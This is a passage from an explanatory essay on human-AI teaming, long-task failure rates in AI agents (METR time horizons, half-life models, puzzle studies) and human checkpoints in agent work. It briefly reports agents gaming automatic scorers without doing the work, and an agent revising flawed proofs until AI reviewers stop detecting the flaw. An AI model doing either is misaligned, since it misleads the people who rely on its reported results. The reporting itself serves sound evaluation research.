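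Part of the pattern also follows from arithmetic. When the AI is the better member, it is right in most disagreements where one member is right. A person who sticks to their own answer with little sense of when the AI is wrong will therefore usually be wrong in these disagreements, and the team will fail the test for human correction. The same behaviour would pass the test with a weaker AI.

The ulcerative colitis study shows how rejecting an AI's advice can help a team. When the clinicians were wrong at first and the AI was right, they rejected its advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. The team still beat its better member by about a point and a half, because the clinicians also rejected the AI's bad advice 494 times.

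### Why not follow whoever is more confident?

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a team can't safely settle disagreements by following its more confident member, even if both members are *calibrated*. A member is calibrated if its probabilities match how often cases turn out to be positive. For example, 90% of the cases to which it gives a 90% probability are positive.

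Here is an example built from their proof. Of 32 scans, 29 show a tumour and 3 are healthy.

- The doctor recognises 27 of the tumours with certainty but can't tell the other 2 from the 3 healthy scans. The doctor gives those five scans a 40% chance of a tumour, calls them all healthy, and is right on 30 of the 32.
- The AI recognises with certainty the 2 tumours that puzzle the doctor, but can't tell the other 27 from the healthy scans. It gives those thirty scans a 90% chance of a tumour, calls them all tumours, and is right on 29 of the 32.

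Both members are calibrated. On the 3 healthy scans, the doctor puts the chance of a tumour at 40% and the AI puts it at 90%. The AI is more confident, so the team follows it and gets all 3 wrong. The team scores 29, no better than the AI and worse than the doctor.

If we add another 32 scans on which the doctor and the AI swap roles, each alone is right on 59 of the 64 scans (92.2%). The team that follows the more confident member is right on 58 (90.6%), fewer than either gets alone.

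Peng and colleagues studied fixed rules that turn members' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging and majority voting. They proved that every such rule does worse than the team's *least* accurate member in at least one situation, unless it essentially always follows the same member. The team can safely depart from that member only when another is completely certain, because a calibrated member who is certain is always right. This suggests a cautious division of labour in which one member decides and the other intervenes only to correct obvious mistakes.

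The theorem shows that a rule can fail, not that it usually will, and it covers only yes-or-no answers scored by accuracy. If members instead give probabilities scored by squared error, the average never scores worse than the less accurate member.

The team in this example could do better by learning from past cases. Whenever one member gives a probability of 40% and the other gives 90%, the scan is healthy. A hospital that recorded both probabilities and the eventual diagnosis would soon notice this, and could then classify all 64 scans correctly. Calibration doesn't tell the team what the two answers mean in combination, because it describes each member separately. Peng and colleagues point out that methods with guarantees either assume independent errors or learn from records like these.

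A doctor who makes the final decision can also look at the scan itself, whereas a rule based on two probabilities has only those numbers as input. The theorem leaves room for good human judgment but shows that confidence alone is not guaranteed to replace it.

### When both make the same mistakes

The either-right ceiling depends on how often the members are wrong together. If e_H and e_A are the human's and the AI's error rates, then

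P(both wrong) = e_H e_A + ρ √(e_H(1 − e_H) e_A(1 − e_A)).

Here ρ is the *error correlation*. It is 0 if the two members' mistakes are independent, and 1 if two equally accurate members are always wrong together. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, the ceiling falls from 96% at ρ = 0 to 89.6% at ρ = 0.4, 84.8% at ρ = 0.7 and 80% at ρ = 1.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how similar people and image classifiers are. They had 145 people and five neural networks sort 1,200 photographs, distorted to four degrees, into 16 categories. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Underlying confidence in each label had a correlation of about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. These correlations can't be put directly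 into the formula above because they describe confidence rather than right and wrong answers.

Because people and networks differed so much, a person and a network often did better together than two people or two networks. This doesn't test for synergy, which would mean comparing a pair with its own members, but it can help a person decide whether to get a second opinion from a machine or another person. Mixed pairs did better only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. They would have done better across a wider range of accuracy gaps if the person and the network had been less correlated.

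The model can also be used to compare a team with its better member. Let s_H and s_A be the strength of the human's and the AI's signals, meaning how clearly each one's confidence separates the true label from the others, relative to the noise. If the noise is the same for both, the best possible combination has strength s_T, where

s_T² = (s_H² + s_A² − 2ρ s_H s_A) / (1 − ρ²).

If the AI is the better member, subtracting s_A² gives the gain from adding the human:

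s_T² − s_A² = (s_H − ρ s_A)² / (1 − ρ²).

This is never negative, so an ideal combination almost always gains something. But if s_H is less than ρ s_A, the gain comes from treating the human's support for an answer as evidence against it, which few hospitals would do. The human's support counts in an answer's favor only if s_H is greater than ρ s_A, so members who are more alike must be closer in ability. If the AI is right 90% of the time on two-option questions, the human must be right more than about 70% of the time when ρ is 0.4, and more than about 82% when ρ is 0.7.

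Even ideal combinations fall well short of the ceiling. In this model, two members who each answer 80% of two-option questions correctly reach 88% together if their signals are uncorrelated, compared with a ceiling of 96%. If their signals have a correlation of 0.4, they reach 84%.

Confidence helped in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Mixed pairs were 63.6% accurate on the most distorted images when the researchers combined only the chosen labels. Adding both members' confidence and a record of the mistakes each tended to make raised their accuracy to 74.8%. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the researchers had fitted their model to images with known answers, which gave them the joint record that the theorem leaves out.

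The networks in that study only classified images. Language models learn from what people have written, so they may share more of our blind spots. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's and language models' errors on forecasting and social-science questions were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

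Byun and Wilder also show why this matters to someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. If the quality of its advice is known, any new information in it can improve a person's estimate. If it is unknown, the person needs a way to use the advice that helps however good or bad the AI turns out to be, within limits the person believes in. In their model, such a method exists when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the human's estimates that is noise).

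Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's and the AI's errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If δ is 0.4 and half of the variation in the person's estimates is noise, γ must be below 0.2. Uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors always meet the condition if δ is above zero. If the errors are positively correlated, meeting it requires a better AI or a worse human. The condition guarantees only that the person will do better with the AI than without it, which is augmentation rather than synergy.

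Shared evidence causes another problem if people don't notice it. Say a blood test makes a disease four times as likely as not, and both the doctor and the AI have seen the result. The correct probability is 80%. A doctor who treats the AI's opinion as separate evidence will multiply the odds to sixteen to one, or 94%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this "correlation neglect". In its model, people who make this mistake still gain from an AI whose information overlaps little with their own. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, even though its advice contains real information. With high overlap, either the person or the AI should decide alone.

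### Is there a correlation above which no team can win?

In a preprint, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim to prove that pooling a human's and an AI's answers can beat the better member only if the correlation between the two members' errors is below an exact threshold, ρ*. Above it, they say, no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can do so. When both members have the same accuracy, a, and it is not far above 50%, they put ρ* at roughly a.

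The mathematics does not support this. For equally accurate members, their formula simplifies to

ρ* = a² / (1 − a).

This equals a only when a is exactly 0.5. Above about 62% accuracy, it exceeds 1, the highest possible correlation, so the formula rules out nothing. At 75% accuracy, it gives 2.25. Guo and colleagues nevertheless use two radiologists with 75% accuracy as their example, and say that an error correlation of 0.80 would probably prevent a gain. They also write that more accurate members need a lower correlation, but a threshold of roughly a would rise with accuracy.

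Their formula for the largest possible gain has a similar problem. For two members with independent errors who are each right 69% of the time (a sensitivity of 1 in their model), it gives a maximum team accuracy of 92.6%, which is above the either-right ceiling of 90.5%. The best possible combination in that model is right 76% of the time.

The impossibility claim also conflicts with Steyvers and colleagues' equation. With equally able members, s_T exceeds either member's own strength by a factor of √(2 / (1 + ρ)). This gain shrinks as the correlation ρ rises, but it disappears only when the correlation is perfect. Guo and colleagues only sketch the key proofs and refer readers to an extended version for the rest, so a fuller argument might support a narrower claim. As stated, the threshold is not a sound basis for deciding whether a team is worth trying.

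Their data are more useful than their theorem. They analysed 4,000 human–AI pairs, using Steyvers and colleagues' images, and found that pairs with an error correlation below their threshold gained 4.2% on average. Pairs above it gained 0.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that lower correlation goes with larger gains, regardless of the exact formula.

Guo and colleagues also limit their claims to pooling the members' existing answers, and exclude discussion that produces new ones. The either-right ceiling has the same limit. Suppose a doctor suspects flu, a language model suggests pneumonia, and both are wrong. If a question from the model about recent travel then reminds the doctor that the patient has just returned from Ghana, they may arrive at malaria, which neither had proposed.

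## Why do models fail on long chains of reasoning, and is this still true?

A person who catches an AI's mistakes partway through a long task can help only if the AI would otherwise fail at it. A *reasoning chain* is a series of steps where later steps depend on earlier ones, such as a long calculation or debugging a program when each fix exposes a new bug. An AI that almost never makes a mistake on a single step can still fail a chain of hundreds of steps.

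Researchers have found many times that models fail on long chains of reasoning, but they disagree about the cause. The length at which models fail has grown from minutes to hours.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any one error ruins the result. It then completes n steps with probability

pⁿ.

Success falls to half after ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps.

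| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Success falls to half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

A model with a 1% error rate per step will usually complete ten steps without a mistake but almost never a thousand, even if its error rate stays constant. Cutting that rate to a tenth lets the model complete chains about ten times as long with the same chance of success. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step therefore matters a great deal on long tasks, though it barely changes scores on short tests.

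Assuming that any error is fatal is often too pessimistic, because an agent (a model that takes many actions using tools) may notice a failed test and fix its mistake. If it fixes nine out of ten of its errors, a 1% error rate per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and the number of steps at which its chance of success drops to 50% rises from 69 to about 690.

### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, using realistic tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it, and then fits a curve of an agent's success rate against that time. The agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is where the curve crosses 80%. These lengths are in human working time, and agents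 typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and found doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On the larger suite, the original GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file.

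Increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

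### The half-life argument

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the step-error model to these results, using minutes of human work instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has roughly the same chance of failing in each minute, however far it has got. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with its 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

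This curve has only one adjustable number, compared with two in METR's, and Ord judged that it fitted about as well. If it is right, models fail more often on long tasks simply because those tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole. Steady progress would also be simple to describe, since halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. A 3.5-minute half-life means an 18% chance of failing in each minute of human work, and a 12-hour half-life means a chance of about 0.1%.

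The argument makes a prediction that METR's data can test. For any agent,

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322.

In late 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for an 80% success rate. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

| Model and task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Prediction for 80% | Ratio |
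|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first suite | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first suite | 289 min | 27 min | 93 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger suite | 4.9 h | 49 min | 95 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, larger suite | 5.9 h | 66 min | 114 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger suite | 12 h | 70 min | 232 min | 0.10 |

Chance explains part of the prediction's error for Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval for the model's 80% horizon on the larger suite runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the prediction. METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the first suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, and suggests that success on a few of the longest tasks raised the model's 50% figure. A few such successes would raise its 80% figure only slightly.

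Still, all five ratios are below 0.322. Kwa and colleagues' 80% horizons were likewise four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter. These shortfalls look systematic, although they aren't independent evidence because the models attempted many of the same tasks.

### Why is the 80% horizon so short?

Self-correction alone can't explain the low ratio. An agent that corrects a fixed share of its errors has a lower failure rate throughout, so both of its horizons grow by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

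Early errors that spread would raise the ratio, which is the wrong direction. A model reads its own earlier output as it works, so a wrong figure at step 10 can mislead it at step 40. If these errors accumulate, failures become more frequent late in a task, so the agent does relatively well on short tasks but its success rate drops steeply as tasks get longer. For example, if the failure rate rises in proportion to the work already done, the ratio is √0.322, or 0.57.

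A falling failure rate would fit better. An agent might misread the instructions and fail in the first few minutes, but rarely go wrong once it has a sound plan. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this explanation in February 2026 and withdrew his half-life hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve,

success rate = exp(−(λt)ᵏ),

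where t is task length and λ sets the overall failure rate. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Every model came out below 1, and most were near 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.15. People doing the same tasks came out at 0.37, so their success rate drops more slowly on very long tasks.

Unequal difficulty can produce the same low ratio even if the failure rate on each task stays constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of a suite's tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Over the whole suite, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures. Beyond a few hours, nearly all successes come from the easy tasks, so the failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

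Tasks of the same length clearly differ in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed another third. If it had an even chance on every task, six attempts at the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. Many of its failures therefore reflect something about the particular task, such as a skill the model lacks, rather than bad luck on a long chain of reasoning.

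### Can the data tell these explanations apart?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves alone cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. When the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve could have come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks whose failure rates rise. Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, so its curve is compatible with both. The evidence that changed Ord's mind therefore does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they progress.

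Zhao uses repeated attempts to examine whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose an agent attempts a two-hour task twice. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding both times is as likely as succeeding once on a four-hour task of the same kind, because both require four hours of work without failing. If the rate falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second half of the four-hour task than in a fresh two-hour attempt, so two successes are as likely as one success on a task longer than four hours. If the rate rises, they are as likely as one success on a shorter task.

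For the median frontier model in METR's data, two successes were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising failure rate. In the first suite, the result was statistically significant for all five frontier models, and it held when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches. In the larger suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. It was not significant for any of the ten frontier models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing.

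There is another reason to doubt that errors build up during these tasks. An agent that always solves some tasks and never solves others will follow every success with another, which also makes two successes look unusually likely. GPT-5 behaves this way on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Zhao acknowledges that the result may arise because human completion time is only a loose measure of difficulty, and that only testing the same task at several lengths could settle this. The preprint is also very recent, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and drafting. It weakens the case for a falling failure rate more than it shows that the rate rises.

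Statisticians also disagree about how long the 80% horizons are. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, directly modelled how tasks differ in difficulty. For a randomly chosen task, he estimated an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15, and about 5 minutes for what was probably Opus 4.5, compared with METR's 42 at the time. A METR researcher replied that METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks. A statistician who works with METR had estimated 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's using a similar statistical model, and suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans for real differences in difficulty.

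The uncertainty is much greater at a 99% success rate, which many uses require. If an agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies 37 seconds. Ord notes that METR's own curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. The data fit both about equally well, so nobody can yet tell from them how long a task can be before an agent's failure rate reaches 1%.

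### Puzzles with a known number of steps

Puzzles avoid much of this difficulty because researchers can add steps without changing the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, crossing a river and rearranging blocks. The researchers gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Models could write up to 64,000 tokens, or fragments of text.

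On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero on large ones. As puzzles approached that size, reasoning models began to write shorter deliberations, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving a model an explicit solution procedure did not help, which suggests that it failed to carry out the steps, not just to find them.

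A constant error rate per move can produce this kind of collapse. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the chain. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 77% of eight-disk towers (255 moves), 36% of ten-disk towers (1,023 moves) and only 2% of twelve-disk towers (4,095 moves). On a graph of success against number of disks, this decline looks like a sudden loss of ability. However, this calculation does not explain why the models began to deliberate less.

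Some of the largest puzzles are also poor tests of reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi with thirteen disks takes 8,191 moves, and at eight tokens a move the answer alone would exceed the token limit. In the river puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs of passengers. Six or more pairs cannot cross in that boat under the puzzle's rules, so failing to get them across is not a mistake. Neither objection applies to the smaller puzzles that models failed. Listing the moves for ten disks takes roughly 8,000 tokens, which leaves ample room for deliberation.

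*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers more tasks than the earlier work. It reports 10,664 runs and compares three possible shapes for the decline in success. The pⁿ curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success usually stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model, so a failure rate measured on one kind of chain is a poor guide to another. None of the three shapes had a slowly rising error rate, which might fit some of the 28 cases better.

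### Keeping track of an exact state

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that the error rate per step rises as the chain gets longer. Their models had to follow a sequence of exact operations and keep track of the resulting state, like following a chess position from a list of moves. A single wrong step counted as failure. Accuracy was 78% after 10 steps, 34% after 30 and below 10% after 50. If the error rate had stayed constant after the first 10 steps, accuracy would have been 47% after 30 steps and 29% after 50.

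In simplified form, their explanation is that

error rate at step d = ε₀ + g × d,

where ε₀ is a base rate and g is the amount that each further step adds. They argue that a model's attention, the mechanism by which it looks back over earlier text, becomes more diffuse as the text grows. Fitted to the accuracies at 10 and 30 steps, the formula gives an error rate of about 2% at the first step and 7% at the fiftieth. It then predicts 9.5% accuracy at 50 steps, which agrees with the reported result. Guo, Wu and Yiu are the same researchers whose correlation threshold for teams failed a basic check, but this formula passes one.

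The fitted curve reaches 80% accuracy at about 9 steps and 50% at about 22, a ratio of 0.42. The ratio is therefore above 0.322 when every step is of the same kind, but well below it on METR's mixed tasks. This points to unequal difficulty as the main reason for METR's low ratios, but only tentatively, because tracking an exact state is very different from writing software.

Letting models hand the exact computation to a program prevented most of the failures. With a program, they scored between 76% and 94%, compared with 17% to 42% when they reasoned in text. GPT-4o went from 28.3% to 89.7%, and o3-mini from 42.1% to 94.2%. Some errors remained, perhaps because a model still has to understand the problem and set it up correctly for the program.

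Other remedies barely helped. Further training on the tasks added 0.9 percentage points, and telling the model to reason for longer added 0.8. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design of these models limits how many steps they can handle, with the chance of success falling to 50% at between 19 and 31 steps. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a model that wrote out the complete state after every step could work out the next state from the latest one alone, however long the history. The tests do show that these models did not do this reliably, and that modest extra training did not teach them to.

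Newer models may also have moved the limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning, so it had to do every step internally before answering. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes of human work. The same project had earlier predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Astra was much better than its predecessors at tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, and it does not count exact steps as Guo and colleagues do. Still, it suggests that a limit found in models from 2024 and 2025 may not be permanent.

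### The end of 2026

METR's original measure can no longer show how long a task the best agents can complete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those.

Agents also sometimes cheat by satisfying a task's automatic scorer without doing the work. An agent that takes a shortcut through an eight-hour task has not shown that it can sustain eight hours of reasoning, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them. The estimated horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored these runs.

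METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

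Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on real tasks than METR's chart suggests. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Naam thinks automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones common in real work. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but the gap between tests and real work is plausible. METR's own tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole.

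METR has also found that horizons differ greatly between fields. Those for mathematics were similar to those for software, but on tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the same gap still holds, an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on these tasks.

### Which long tasks do models still fail?

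Any worker with a constant chance of error at each step will do well on short chains of reasoning and become unreliable on long ones, so this pattern isn't unique to current AI. People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, though more slowly. For a team, the useful question is whether the AI's reasoning will fail before the job is finished.

Models have quickly improved at long software tasks with automatic tests. A one-hour task was far beyond GPT-4 in 2023, while Claude Opus 4.6 completes such tasks about 80% of the time. Models still fail on much longer projects, and perhaps on short ones that demand 99% reliability. A plan that relies on agents failing at tasks of a particular length could be out of date within a year.

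The original problem is still clearest when models do exact sequential reasoning in text, at least in the models that Guo and colleagues tested. An agent that can run code needs to reason this way much less. If a program can carry out such steps correctly, a team gains little from having a person check them by hand.

The question's focus on long chains is misleading where models lack judgment. Models are still worse than people at scoring arguments, even though that is a short task, so splitting a long project into shorter pieces won't remove that weakness. Nor will it help with tasks that a model fails on every attempt because it lacks a particular skill. In both cases, the team needs a person who can supply the missing judgment or skill.

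## Can human intervention carry a model through a long task?

A person can help a model through a long task by dividing it into parts, inspecting each part before the model goes on, and having it redo the parts that fail. This keeps an early mistake from ruining everything after it. In several experiments, agents finished more long tasks with human help than alone. But automatic tests and AI reviewers can provide much of this benefit, so a person is worth having only for what those tools can't do.

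### A hundred steps with ten checkpoints

If any error is fatal and nobody checks the work, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Now add a *checkpoint*, a point where someone inspects the work before it continues, after every ten steps. The model gets a whole ten-step segment right with probability q = 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. The checker catches a share d of the faulty segments, raises no false alarms, and has the model redo a segment until it passes. A segment that has passed is right with probability

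q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d)).

If the checker catches 80% of faulty segments, each segment has a 97.9% chance of ending up correct, and all ten are correct in 81% of runs. If the checker catches only half, the chance per segment is 95.0%, and all ten are correct in 60% of runs.

The table varies the number of checkpoints. With one checkpoint, the checker sees only the finished result, and the model starts over if it fails. The last two columns are averages for a checker who catches 80%.

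| Checkpoints | Success if the checker catches 80% | Success if the checker catches 50% | Steps the model takes | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 74% | 54% | 203 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 80% | 59% | 117 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 81% | 60% | 108 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 82% | 60% | 101 | 101 |

Inspecting only the finished result doubles the success rate, but the model has to do about twice as much work. Adding checkpoints mainly reduces this rework. It does little about errors that the checker can't see, so going from five checkpoints to a hundred adds less than two percentage points to the success rate. A checker who catches 80% of errors instead of 50% adds about twenty. The row for one checkpoint is probably too favourable, because an error is harder to find in a hundred steps than in ten.

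False alarms do little harm here. If the checker also rejects 10% of good segments, the success rate falls only from 81% to 79%, and the model takes 120 steps instead of 108. A false alarm makes the model try the segment again, whereas a person who overrules a correct answer replaces it with a wrong one. Sending work back is therefore safer than correcting it by hand, as long as the model can do the work.

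That condition often doesn't hold, because models fail some tasks on every attempt, as METR found with GPT-5. If the model can't do one of the ten segments, the cycle will end only when the checker accepts a faulty attempt. Someone has to notice this and do the segment themselves.

### Why have a person do the checking?

The checker in this calculation could also be a model. If a second model catches 80% of faulty segments, the success rate is 81% without human help. A person improves the outcome only by checking better or more cheaply than another model would.

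A person can improve checking by catching errors that the model misses. Suppose a model catches half of the faulty segments and a person catches 80% of those it misses. Together they catch 90%, and 90% of runs succeed. If they tend to miss the same errors, the person adds much less.

Repeated review by a model can also make errors harder to find. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which AI reviewers must approve each piece of mathematical work. An agent that can't repair a flawed argument sometimes revises it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. In the calculation, d would then fall with every attempt. In other cases, agents and reviewers disagree endlessly while the reasoning gets worse. Early users learned to recognise such cycles and trusted the results less, but Zheng and colleagues warn that people also find it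 hard to untangle arguments that have been through this process.

### The cost of attention

At each checkpoint, a person has to regain the context of the project and then inspect the work. Suppose regaining context takes 15 minutes and checking each step takes half a minute. With ten checkpoints, the inspections take about 3 hours 40 minutes. With five, they take about 2 hours 30 minutes, and the success rate falls by less than one percentage point. A team should use fewer checkpoints when regaining context takes longer.

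People may also lack the information to judge what they see. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) criticises systems that ask a person to approve an agent's decisions at key points, because these systems rely on people deciding well with minimal context. A traveller might approve a flight with a tight connection without seeing how it limits the rest of the trip. An agent can explore many possible plans, but the person usually sees only the one it proposes.

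AI can also produce work far faster than people can check it. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, but an expert may need days to verify it. Because the agents do much of the work out of sight, users can lose track of which parts of an argument are solid. The system therefore adds margin notes that give the source of each claim and flag the parts its reviewers dispute.

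In *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations as they used Claude for projects from their own jobs. Participants rated the collaboration slightly lower in sessions where they and the agent did more at the same time (a correlation of −0.24). The effort of coordinating may explain this, but so might harder projects.

### What happens when people step in?

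Few experiments on agents measure all three scores needed to test for synergy. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) does, using a browser extension. The agent proposes each action, such as clicking a button, and carries it out after five seconds unless the person objects. The person can take over at any point and later hand control back.

| Model | Agent alone | Human alone | Both | Steps taken by the person |
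|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 89% | 95% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 89% | 81% | 47% |

With GPT-4o, the team did better than either the human or the model alone, but it beat the human by only six points, or fewer than two of the 27 tasks. The human participants were three of the researchers, so ordinary users might do worse. The reduction in human effort is more convincing, since people took about one step per task instead of ten. With the much weaker Llama model, the team did worse than the person alone. The tasks were also short, taking the teams seven to nine steps on average.

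In a larger follow-up, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people completed 400 web tasks with the same tool. The summary table lists the human share of actions as 22% on standard tasks and 16% on tasks that participants chose, but the total counts of human and agent actions imply 35%. People stepped in to correct errors, to add preferences they had not mentioned, and to get past obstacles such as drop-down menus. Some intervened briefly and handed control back, while others stepped in late and finished the task themselves.

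Longer tasks leave more room for human help. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 programming tasks that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. In one condition, a person gave the agent a plan before it started. In another, the agent could ask for guidance up to three times, and the person could explain what to do next but not write the code. Agents could also retry without human help after seeing which tests they had failed.

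| Help | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Test results and retries | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Human guidance | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Human plan and guidance | 50.0% | 61.7% |

With both kinds of human help, success more than tripled, and people intervened only about twice per task. But test results and retries alone produced most of that improvement. Human help added 10 points beyond that for GPT-5.3-Codex and about 7 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is weak evidence because there were only 20 tasks. The tests also relied on human work, since people had written them, and creating each task took an average of 40 hours.

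A plan was the most efficient form of help, bringing slightly more success than retries in less than half the running time. Many failures began early, and in about 40% of runs these two agents completed less than 30% of the required work. A checkpoint halfway through would have come too late for those runs. However, the plans may have been unusually good, because every task already had a human-written solution.

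Those solutions also mean that an expert with enough time can complete all 20 tasks, so a team that completes 62% doesn't show synergy. The team is much faster, with runs of about 35 minutes instead of more than 16 hours of expert work. The agents scored low without help partly because Feng and colleagues had discarded most of the tasks that Codex could already do in an earlier test.

### Better results, or different ones?

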